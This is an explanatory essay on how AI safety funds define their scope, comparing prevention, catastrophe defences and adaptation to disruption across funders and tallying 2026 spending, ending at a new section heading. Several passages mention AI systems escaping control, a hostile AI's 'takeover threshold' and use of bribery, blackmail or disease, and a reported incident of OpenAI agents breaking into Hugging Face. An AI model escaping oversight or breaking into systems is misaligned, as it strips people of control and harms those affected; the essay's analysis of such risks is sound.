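# Should AI safety funding cover societal resilience as well as the prevention of catastrophe?

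## What do prevention, adaptation and societal resilience mean?

An AI safety fund is a philanthropic, public or industry fund whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. A fund's scope is the rule that determines which work it may pay for. Some funds pay only for work on AI systems themselves, or only for work against the worst outcomes. Others also pay to help hospitals, workers, schools and public institutions withstand the effects of AI systems already in wide use. Writers on AI use words such as prevention, adaptation and resilience in different senses, so the argument over which scope is right is hard to follow unless these words are defined first.

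A grantmaker might receive three applications. A university group wants money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. A public health laboratory wants to detect unfamiliar pathogens early, because AI could help someone design one. A training college wants to retrain office workers who have lost their jobs to AI. All three applicants can truthfully say that their work would reduce harm from AI, but the budget is too small to fund them all.

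Real funding programmes contain this mixture. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes a programme of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation that covers the safety of AI models, defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The Foundation runs its work on jobs as a separate programme but counts it as part of the same agenda.

The applications address different dangers. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as a terrorist group might do to make a weapon. Loss of control is AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Either could end in catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or worse, although each fund may set its own threshold. Job loss is a different kind of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,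 Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to shape, puts it among "systemic risks", which come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society more than from any particular thing an AI system can do.

### Prevention and adaptation

In AI safety, prevention is work that stops people from building or releasing a dangerous AI system, or stops the system from behaving dangerously. Examples include alignment research and the filters that developers place on their models. The word has a broader meaning in disaster management. The Southern African Development Community's *Key concepts* uses it for any attempt to avoid the harm from a hazard completely, including by making people less exposed to it. Moving a village off a flood plain would count as prevention under this definition, even though the river still floods. In AI safety, the equivalent step is called adaptation.

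The standard definition of adaptation, from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), is reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of the capability to more developers and users. Suppose a thousand users already have a model that can help design viruses. A preventive measure would change the model or the number of users, while an adaptive measure would take both as fixed and reduce the resulting harm. Expected harm is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so adaptation includes measures that make an epidemic less likely as well as those that make it smaller.

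Bernardi and colleagues compare prevention and adaptation with climate policy, where mitigation cuts greenhouse gas emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens anyway. They propose adaptation as a complement to prevention, and they expect prevention to become harder as more developers become able to build advanced systems.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, uses cars as a more familiar comparison. British-style road safety came partly from changes to the vehicle, such as crumple zones and airbags, and partly from changes around it, such as speed limits, awareness campaigns and new attitudes to drink-driving.

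### From an AI model to an outbreak

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use leads to an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Society can intervene at four points: it can modify the capability, avoid dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, and remedy the wider impact. Their examples are election manipulation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and a gradual handover of decisions to AI, but the chain fits a pathogen equally well. The dangerous use would be a person using an AI model to make and release a virus, the initial harm would be the first infections, and the wider impact would be the outbreak that follows.

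**Modifying the capability** means changing what the model can do or who can use it. A developer can try to remove knowledge of virology from a model after training, which is called unlearning. The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that developers also use software to detect and block suspicious queries, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities. These measures are all prevention, while the three remaining points of intervention are adaptation.

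**Avoiding dangerous use** starts from the assumption that the person has obtained a capable model anyway. To make a virus, the person needs physical materials as well as instructions, possibly including DNA that a company manufactures to order. Bengio and colleagues list two measures at this point: screening systems that flag dangerous genetic sequences before the company makes them, and checks on who the customer is. Avoidance can work by denying an attacker the materials or by deterring the attempt with a credible threat of punishment.

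**Defending against the initial harm** means limiting how many people the virus initially infects if the screening fails too and the person releases it. Zaremba's list of technologies for the OpenAI Foundation to strengthen includes protective equipment and systems that clean indoor air, both of which could stop a virus from reaching its first victims.

**Remedying later harm** begins once the first patients are ill. Early detection networks can identify the pathogen, contact tracing and quarantine can slow its spread, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics can limit deaths. Responders can take these steps without knowing whether an AI model had any part in the attack.

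Each stage assumes that the one before it has failed. This is defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends a similar arrangement against AI-assisted weapons. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists its layers as access restriction, precursor screening, misuse detection, and deterrence and response.

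The same measure can fall into different stages. A vaccine is a defence if people receive it before the release and a remedy if they receive it afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues also let the analyst choose, to some extent, what counts as the initial harm. If it were a citywide epidemic instead of the first infection, early detection would be a defence instead of a remedy.

Even the border between prevention and adaptation is unclear in one of their examples. Their defences against losing control to AI decision-makers include research to ensure that AI systems act according to human wishes where humans cannot supervise them, which most people in the field would call alignment research. A grantmaker who adopted the scheme would still need to decide such cases one by one.

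### Societal resilience

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the shocks and harms of general-purpose AI. Resistance lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock beforehand. Absorption keeps essential functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal functioning, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage.

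Resilience can mean resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to very different harms. A country might resist a biological attack by screening DNA orders, absorb its effects through quarantine, recover with stockpiled medicines and adapt by strengthening international biosecurity rules. It might resist job losses by monitoring which occupations are at risk, absorb them with unemployment insurance, recover through retraining and adapt by offering lifelong education. Grant proposals from a laboratory and a training college can therefore both be requests for resilience funding.

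Sources disagree about how resilience and adaptation are related. Bengio and colleagues treat adaptation as one part of resilience. Bernardi and colleagues use adaptation for the whole range of measures taken after diffusion, and resilience for society's capacity to carry out those measures by identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and checking whether they work. In their terms, quarantining a city during an outbreak is adaptation, while training the epidemiologists who will know when to call for a quarantine builds resilience. The difference seldom matters to a funder, who can pay for either, but it explains why some writers treat the two words as synonyms.

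A smaller difference between definitions could affect which projects get grants. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* omits "resist" and lists only absorbing, adapting and recovering. A fund that copied the glossary into its rules could turn down DNA screening, which acts before any shock. A fund that copied the fuller definition would accept DNA screening, but it would also accept independent audits of AI systems before deployment. Bengio and colleagues count these audits as a form of resistance, though they are prevention in the ordinary sense.

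Resilience work can be divided into two broad kinds by the size of the harm. Catastrophe defences, such as biodefence, cyberdefence and incident response, are meant to keep AI-enabled harm from becoming a catastrophe. Adaptation to disruption deals with harms short of catastrophe, such as job loss, effects on children and weakened institutions. Researchers often put both under one heading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, sets resilience goals that range from preparing for biological and chemical threats to helping the public recognise AI-made propaganda and scams.

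Defences against catastrophe can address loss of control as well as misuse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers cases where people must restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system that has escaped control. The shutdown could itself do great harm, so the proposed work includes preparing society to live through it.

### Preserving a system or transforming it

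These uses share an older ambiguity about what a resilient society does after a shock. *Disaster Risk Resilience* (Graveline and Germain, 2022) collects definitions of resilience from several disciplines. Engineers mean a material's ability to bend without breaking and the speed at which it returns to its earlier state. In 1973, the ecologist C. S. Holling used the word to mean a natural system's ability to absorb disturbance while the relationships within it stay the same. Researchers who study human communities together with their environments later emphasised the capacity to learn and reorganise.

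Official definitions of resilience have widened in the same direction. The United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* describes a resilient community as one that resists, absorbs, accommodates and recovers. The current definition, in the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's entry *Resilience*, adds "adapt to" and "transform" but keeps the preservation and restoration of essential structures in the same sentence.

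Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, brought this problem into work on AI with a method for measuring how well a country could handle AI risks, using indicators such as stocks of medical supplies or the number of cybersecurity professionals. Drawing on earlier research, they distinguish three kinds of capacity. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to respond to a shock and recover from it, adaptive capacity is the longer-term ability to plan and adjust, and transformative capacity is the ability to put the whole system on a new path.

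They point out that coping, in the usual sense, preserves a system's existing structure and identity, while adaptation and transformation can require people to give up parts of that structure and identity. In their own framework, they treat lasting change as part of adaptive capacity rather than as a separate category.

The tension matters in practice for a grantmaker because applications could describe two very different policies as economic resilience. Unemployment insurance supports workers until they find another job and leaves the labour market much as it was, whereas a permanent income that does not depend on having a job would change the purpose of the labour market. Biodefence has a milder contrast between a larger stockpile for the existing emergency services and a permanent AI-assisted system for monitoring disease.

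*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework from countries to companies. It warns that resilience could become "an empty buzzword" and argues that resilience is always to a particular threat. An applicant can remove most of the ambiguity by naming the threat and saying which parts of society should come through it unchanged.

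### Two questions in one dispute

People who disagree about the scope of AI safety funding usually disagree about whether a fund should pay for defences that act after dangerous AI has spread, whether it should pay to reduce harms that fall short of catastrophe, or both. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, so the table uses rows for one and columns for the other. Each cell gives one example of fundable work, or two where it covers different kinds of work.

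| | Catastrophic harm | Lesser harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Work on the AI system** | Alignment research | Child-safety features in chatbots |
| **Work on society** | Vaccines; screening of DNA orders | Income support for people who lose work to AI |

The upper row is prevention. The lower row is societal resilience, with defences against catastrophe on the left and adaptation to disruption on the right. Of the three applications on the grantmaker's desk, the university group's belongs at the top left, the public health laboratory's at the bottom left and the training college's at the bottom right. None belongs at the top right. An example of work there would be a developer changing how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager, which modifies an AI system, as alignment research does, but addresses harm on a different scale.

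A fund that describes its scope as "prevention only" could mean any of three things. If it means preventing AI systems from doing harm, it excludes the lower row of the table and can pay for alignment research and safer chatbots but not vaccines. If it means preventing catastrophe, it excludes the right-hand column and can pay for vaccines but not safer chatbots. If it means only work that meets both conditions, alignment research is the only example in the table it can fund.

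"Resilience" is no more precise. Zaremba uses it for work in all four cells, including model safety, whereas Bernardi and colleagues use it only for what society does once a capability has spread. Two funds could both announce resilience programmes and share no eligible applicants if one paid only for biodefence and the other only for retraining.

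## How do funds define their scope, and where does the money go?

AI safety funds mostly define their scope by four criteria: how severe the harm would be, whether the work changes AI models or the systems around them, at what point the work interrupts the harm, and whom the harm affects. An application can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, a plan to retrain office workers fails if a fund requires catastrophic harm, but passes if it favours people who have lost work to AI.

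### Severity of the harm

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, chooses which AI work to fund mainly by how severe the potential harm is. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that most of the $7 billion the organization has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who launched it in 2011.

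Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the fund's AI grants focus on "the highest-stakes risks." They name extreme misuse (such as engineered pathogens or surveillance that entrenches an authoritarian government), loss of control over advanced AI agents, and rapid changes that strain institutions and lead to global security threats. Their example of the last is military and information systems that change faster than governments can react, so that a crisis escalates by accident.

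Work on weakened institutions can therefore qualify, provided the weakness could plausibly lead to war or something comparable. A project on AI-written spam in local planning consultations probably wouldn't meet that condition. Berger and Oehlsen also say they often find proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms too restrictive, and are typically sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks.

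The current page for Coefficient Giving's AI safety fund, *Navigating Transformative AI*, states a wider purpose: to reduce the risk of global catastrophe and to help society prepare for major advances in AI. The organisation defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The page lists "drastic societal change" as a possible danger to civilisation, alongside misuse and loss of control.

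The fund's list of supported work is narrower than its purpose. It covers technical safety research, governance and policy, training and other field-building, and projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrived soon. Governance research could include plans for an AI emergency or economic upheaval, but the list doesn't include direct funding for hospital air filters or courses for unemployed workers.

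A fund that limits its scope by severity can still study lesser harms. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch's expansion includes new programmes on the economics of AI.

Another part of Coefficient Giving considers funding some adaptation to disruption. Its *Request for Proposals* on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI lists several projects it might support, including technical help for emerging economies whose labour markets AI could disrupt. Mousa, a programme officer there, says the call is open worldwide to individuals, universities, think tanks, non-profits and some companies, and that grants usually last two years. An institution with a broad scope can therefore run a narrow fund, and an applicant whom one programme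 turns away may be eligible for another.

A fund's practical scope can change while its written rule stays the same. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026, and the organisation then moved staff time from that call to finding gaps in the field on its own. Governance remained in scope, but outside groups lost one way to ask for money. Another invitation, Project Tailwind, is for founders of new organisations that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

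Two smaller funders in the same tradition also define their scope by the severity of harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supports organisations that work on humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics.

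### AI models or the systems around them

The British government set a different scope for its Systemic Safety Grants, which the UK AI Security Institute runs. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the guidance for applicants, illustrates this scope with the example of AI-generated misinformation. The grants can fund a project to help people trust legitimate digital content even when AI output is often unreliable, but not a project to train a model to be more factual.

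The rule applies regardless of how severe the harm is, so the guidance invites work on identifying pathogens early and screening genetic orders, as well as on worker retraining, teaching methods, insurance, courts, transport and trust in elections. These projects fill the whole lower row of the table in the previous section, which includes both catastrophe defences and adaptation to disruption. However, the guidance prioritises work on AI as people may deploy it within two to five years over work on highly advanced capabilities that may take much longer.

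Some eligible projects are close to the border between resilience and prevention. One suggested topic is infrastructure for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. This infrastructure includes identifiers for agents, logs of their activity and real-time monitoring. These tools don't change the model itself, so they count as work on systems, but their purpose is to detect and stop dangerous behaviour by AI, which is prevention in the terms set out earlier.

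The AI Security Institute says in *Grants* that its programme aims to increase societal resilience to AI-related risks. It has closed applications and chosen 20 projects, which are now under way. The institute describes the programme as the first grant scheme it has delivered and gives no date for a second round.

Researchers who work on models can apply to other programmes at the same institute. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and covers problems such as attempts to bypass the safeguards on AI systems. The institute also created the Alignment Project, a research programme with outside partners. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts that programme's total funding at £27 million. The systemic safety call excluded work on models as a division of labour within the institute, not as a judgement that such work matters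 less.

Industry money, by contrast, has gone to work on AI systems and ways of testing them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports a pooled AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund started in late 2023 and totals over $10 million. It aims to expand AI safety research, promote responsible development of the most advanced models and make independent, standardised evaluations possible.

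Cooperative AI set unusually explicit exclusions in a funding call on the safety of systems with many interacting AI agents. It would not fund AI that helps people negotiate, AI in democratic institutions, or conceptual or policy work with no technical element. It also excluded technical projects on inequality in who can deploy capable agents, a subject it described as related but part of a distinct agenda.

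The Hewlett Foundation's Emerging Technology and Security Initiative starts with the systems an attacker might strike. The foundation committed $100 million over five years to three areas: protecting essential systems such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals from AI-enabled threats; reducing security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing; and helping governments write rules for these technologies (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). Most of the first area is catastrophe defence, but the foundation also counts "the information ecosystem" as essential infrastructure, which could bring in lesser harms such as scams and propaganda.

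### The point at which the work takes effect

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, divides work by the stage a disaster has reached. Its *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes three layers of defence. Prevention reduces the chance that someone deploys a dangerous AI system. Response reduces the chance that the system gains power widely enough to cause a global catastrophe. Resilience reduces the chance that a global catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential.

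It then defines resilience more specifically as work that raises the "takeover threshold", the point at which an AI system is capable enough to disempower humanity. If officials could disconnect a rogue system quickly and were trained to resist bribery and blackmail, the system would have to be more capable to seize control. Vaccines and other pandemic defences could also raise the threshold, because a hostile AI system might otherwise use a disease as a weapon.

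This definition combines a late stage with the most severe harm. It includes shutdown plans, general disaster preparedness and limits on AI in nuclear weapons control. It would exclude most retraining schemes, because retraining workers does not by itself make a country harder for an AI system to overpower.

Founders Pledge granted $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a policy research organisation in Washington, to study how the United States government detects and responds to advanced AI threats. The researchers were to look for ways to make AI development more visible to the public, recognise early warning incidents, and improve cooperation between companies and officials in containing them. Containing an early incident fits the response layer better than the resilience layer, but Founders Pledge uses "resilience" for everything between the deployment of a dangerous system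 and the moment it becomes an existential threat, which in practice includes both layers.

Later grants from the same Global Catastrophic Risks Fund went mostly to prevention. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports five awards totalling about $1.16 million. Three of them, worth $763,000, support tests of AI models and a shared format for the results. A fourth pays for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. The fifth, worth $301,600, keeps about 130 organisations in contact so that they can respond together to events such as a major model release. This grant comes closest to the resilience work that Founders Pledge had earlier called neglected.

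### The people affected and the people who act

Humanity AI, an initiative of ten philanthropies, defines its scope around the people whose lives AI changes. Its *Open Call for Proposals* offers $10 million for American work on education, labour and the economy, and the arts. The people most affected must set each project's goals and lead the work. Examples include educators who write guidelines for AI in schools and workers who organise against AI surveillance.

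This rule can exclude work whose subject fits the call. A university economist who studied job losses without involving workers would be ineligible, because the call excludes projects that are primarily research and don't advance community leadership. It also excludes projects whose main aim is to teach people to use AI or to spread particular AI products. Humanity AI therefore funds adaptation to disruption that gives people power over AI, but not training to work with the technology, which is a common form of adaptation.

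The Astralis Foundation selects projects by who can act on AI's risks. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada, which influence AI through chip supply, diplomacy and independent testing but don't lead its development. The call responds to catastrophic dangers: new weapons, unchecked concentrations of power, and AI systems that disempower or destroy humanity. The foundation wants projects that help these countries recognise the stakes, gain leverage, use it to make AI safer, and help the United States and China coordinate. A similar proposal about American domestic regulation would not clearly fit.

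### The OpenAI Foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company OpenAI, has by far the largest announced commitment in this field, but it spent very little on grants until recently. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports from tax filings that the non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), that included $1 million for the industry's AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for the University of California, Berkeley, to study how to align AI systems that surpass human abilities ("superalignment").

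In October 2025 the company reorganised and gave the non-profit a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and AI resilience. WTOP News notes that the Foundation set no time frame. It also announced a single sum for both areas, so outsiders could not tell how much would go to reducing risks from AI and how much to medical research. A smaller programme, already under way, distributed $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in 2025.

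On 24 March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by board chair Taylor, set out the first plan with a deadline. The Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Some of this money would count towards the $25 billion, which would last at least 25 years at $1 billion a year. The resilience programme had three initial areas: AI's effects on children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models.

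Two months later the Foundation created a separate programme for jobs. The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, citing Reuters, reported a commitment of $250 million for research, help for people who lose work, and ideas for sharing the economic gains from AI. The Foundation planned to announce the first specific projects later in the year.

About a week after that announcement, Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme, said that OpenAI's early team had believed a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical problem of alignment. He still called alignment critical, but "only one part of the puzzle". His list of initial areas kept Taylor's three and added cybersecurity, with a focus on important organisations that can't afford strong defences. The programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants across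 these areas, with details to follow.

The OpenAI Foundation counts model safety as resilience, so a rise in its resilience spending could mean more alignment research, more protective equipment or more studies of teenagers who use chatbots. Coefficient Giving's AI programme, by contrast, centres on technical safety, and biosecurity has a separate budget.

The larger awards that followed went mainly to medicine. The Foundation had announced its first $100 million for life sciences in April. Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* reports a $100 million gift in August to the Common Health Coalition, which helps people get treatment for hepatitis C, and calls the gift the Foundation's largest so far. On 15 September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. These health awards total about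 $325 million, two and a half times the resilience grants that Zaremba mentioned.

On 1 October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 American non-profits that would share $50 million. They work in community support, arts and local journalism, and can use the money to explore how AI might strengthen their services. The Rockefeller Foundation then announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services through AI. Both programmes might make institutions stronger, but they mainly promote useful applications of AI, so someone adding up spending on risk reduction could reasonably leave them out.

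OpenAI's corporate offers are separate from these grants. *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says the company will provide $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. Water utilities, electricity operators and community banks are among the first intended users. The work is a defence against catastrophe, but the company is supplying its own products at a reduced price, not money from the Foundation that utilities could spend as they choose.

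### The rules compared

The table uses each fund's own description of its purpose. "None stated" means the fund describes its priorities but lists no exclusions. The fund would probably still reject a proposal outside those priorities.

| Fund | Stated purpose | Included | Excluded | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Navigating Transformative AI | Reduce the risk of global catastrophe and help society prepare | Technical safety, governance, field-building, urgent projects | None stated; priority to the highest-stakes risks | On track for over $1 billion in AI safety commitments | 2026 |
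| Founders Pledge, Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Defend the world against global risks such as misaligned AI | Model evaluation, policy coordination, resilience to takeover | None stated | About $1.16 million in AI grants | First half of 2026 |
| AI Security Institute, Systemic Safety Grants | Increase societal resilience to AI-related risks | Infrastructure, biosecurity, education, labour market | Work on AI models | 20 projects | Closed to applicants |
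| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Expand AI safety research and minimise risks | Research on advanced models, independent evaluation | None stated | Over $10 million | From late 2023 |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | Reduce AI's risks so that society can gain its benefits | Biodefence, cyberdefence, model safety, effects on young people | Jobs, which have a separate programme | Over $130 million in grants being finalised | Mid-2026 |
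| Hewlett Foundation, Emerging Technology and Security Initiative | Foster innovation and support safe development | Infrastructure, technological vulnerabilities, governance | None stated | $100 million over five years | July 2026 |
| Humanity AI, open call | Give communities power to shape AI | Community-led work on education, labour and arts | AI literacy, AI adoption, research alone | $10 million | September 2026 |
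| Astralis Foundation, middle powers call | Help middle powers make the AI transition safe | Leverage, safety policy, coordination, field-building | Work unrelated to middle powers | About $10 million | Closes 23 October 2026 |

Only Coefficient Giving and Founders Pledge state their purpose mainly in terms of global catastrophe. Both pay for some work outside AI systems, so neither fits the strictest version of "prevention only", which would fund only work on AI systems to prevent catastrophic harm. The AI Safety Fund comes closest, although its stated purpose is to minimise risks in general, with no threshold of severity.

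### What charters and donors allow

Grantmakers aren't always free to change these rules, because a charter limits what they can fund. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. That mission is broad enough to cover Alzheimer's research as well as alignment. A board with a narrower charter might need legal authority to make the same grants.

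A fund's public pledge can be narrower than its charter. The OpenAI Foundation pledged its $25 billion to health and AI resilience. Because Zaremba places the separate jobs programme within the broader resilience agenda, the Foundation could count the jobs money towards the pledge or treat it as an addition. Counting it would leave less of the $25 billion for biodefence and model safety.

Donors also impose their own limits. Coefficient Giving recommends grants, but its largest funding partner, Good Ventures, can decline them. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that Good Ventures sometimes passes over opportunities that its advisers consider outstanding, and gives conservative groups working on AI policy as a possible example. That restriction would depend on the recipient's politics rather than on whether the project is prevention or resilience. A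 written scope can therefore look wider than the range of organisations that will actually be funded.

Having more donors can loosen such restrictions. If one donor refuses to fund a policy group, a grantmaker with several donors can look for another who will. According to Stanford PACS (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. Many of its main grantees also want only a minority of their income to come from a single source, so a fund may be unable to give more to an organisation that is well within its scope.

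Rules about legal status and remit also limit who can receive money. Humanity AI requires the lead organisation to be a tax-exempt American charity, and individuals need such a charity to sponsor them. The AI Security Institute asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that fits its government remit. A community group in Kenya or a think tank opposed to the institute's priorities could have a strong project and still find no suitable programme.

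A grant may still carry conditions after it is awarded. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research. Resolution says that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The base grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund others' alignment research and services shared across the field. Resolution decides the scope of that funding itself.

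### How the money divides

Funders use their own spending categories, so dividing the money between prevention, catastrophe defences and adaptation to disruption involves judgement. Coefficient Giving has the longest comparable series of figures. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

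Its biosecurity grants grew at a similar rate, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the part of 2026 that the announcement covers. Biosecurity's share of the combined AI safety and biosecurity total was about 15 per cent in 2024, 16 per cent in 2025 and 13 per cent in 2026, so the balance changed little despite a sixfold increase in AI safety funding. The 2026 share is probably an underestimate, because it compares biosecurity grants for part of the year with projected AI safety funding for the full year.

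The next table widens the 2026 estimate by adding the largest announced sums from other funders. It counts all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money as prevention and all its biosecurity money as catastrophe defence, and it includes one-fifth of Hewlett's five-year initiative. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants are in a separate row because the Foundation hadn't said how they were split among model safety, biodefence, cyberdefence and young people.

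| Kind of work | Money counted | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments | $1,000 million | 64% |
| Catastrophe defences | Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants; Hewlett | $170 million | 11% |
| Adaptation to disruption | OpenAI Foundation's jobs programme; Humanity AI | $260 million | 17% |
| Mixed | OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | $130 million | 8% |

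Prevention has the largest share however the mixed money is classified. Counting all of it as catastrophe defences would raise their share to 19 per cent, while counting it all as adaptation to disruption would raise that share to 25 per cent. Including the British alignment money and the smaller calls would change the percentages only slightly.

The figure for disruption is much less certain, because almost all of it is a pledge. The jobs programme had announced $250 million but no specific projects, and Humanity AI was still inviting applications. Without those two sums, funding for adaptation to disruption falls to zero and prevention rises to 77 per cent of the rest. Counting the $50 million that the OpenAI Foundation awarded to community groups in October would raise disruption to about 4 per cent, if those grants address disruption at all.

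Commitments also overstate what recipients spend in a year. Epoch's $68 million covers three years. A recent grant of more than $70 million covers two years at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might resist human oversight. Resolution may never receive its conditional $52 million. The 2026 total for prevention is therefore best read as the value of commitments made that year, including some that Coefficient Giving had not yet made when it published the projection.

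The categories also overlap. Epoch's data could help a labour ministry as easily as a safety researcher, and a graduate of a field-building course might work in emergency planning, so Coefficient Giving's prevention total is probably too high. Its biosecurity grants complicate the defence total, because they also reduce the danger from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents unrelated to AI. Taylor included naturally occurring outbreaks in the OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity plans.

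The estimate omits companies' spending on their own products. If it included OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidised cyberdefence, spending on catastrophe defences would exceed spending on prevention. A fair comparison would then also have to include what AI companies spend on making their models safe, which Zaremba calls substantial, and what governments spend on public health and unemployment benefits. The table is useful only for showing where philanthropic money goes.

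Coefficient Giving's grants are only part of philanthropic spending on AI safety. It estimated that donors gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, some 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a total of roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million would have been 22 to 37 per cent. Other donors therefore supplied most of the money in 2024, and they could have divided it differently.

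### Money from AI company listings

These proportions could change quickly if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Their founders, employees and associated charities own stakes that would be much easier to turn into grants after a listing. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that if donors spent 10 per cent of those assets a year, as Ransohoff had modelled, annual giving would rise by around $40 billion.

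That figure covers all American philanthropy, of which AI safety is a small part. Fortune (2026) reported that charitable giving in the United States totalled $617.2 billion in 2025, so the increase would be about 6 per cent. It also cited a lower Forbes estimate that roughly $300 billion of new wealth could reach philanthropy over several years. Some of the new donors already have other priorities. A campaign against factory farming, whose organisers held dinners at AI companies, raised $2.3 million.

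If even 2.5 per cent of $40 billion went to AI safety, it would equal the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. The scope rules of whoever received that money would then matter as much as those of every existing fund. Berger expected many of Anthropic's donors to act as individuals and said his organisation had "basically no idea" how much money they would bring to it.

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warns that if future grants depend on AI shares, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on their market value. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. The argument applies better to future grants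 funded by AI shares than to this one, because Coefficient Giving has drawn most of its funds from a fortune made at Facebook.

Neither listing had happened when Berger spoke in late August. On 3 September Reuters reported that both companies were still preparing to list. Later that month Entrevue reported that OpenAI was considering a listing at a valuation of about $1 trillion. It put the Foundation's stake at $250 billion, compared with about $180 billion for the Gates Foundation and its associated assets at the end of 2025. The stake had nearly doubled on paper in a year, while the Foundation's grant target remained $1 billion.

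Coefficient Giving has begun to prepare before any of the new money arrives. It is making larger grants because organisations need time to hire and plan, and it expects stronger organisations to make better use of later donations. It has also cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving still names staff time as the main obstacle to doing more.

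## Why pay only to prevent catastrophe?

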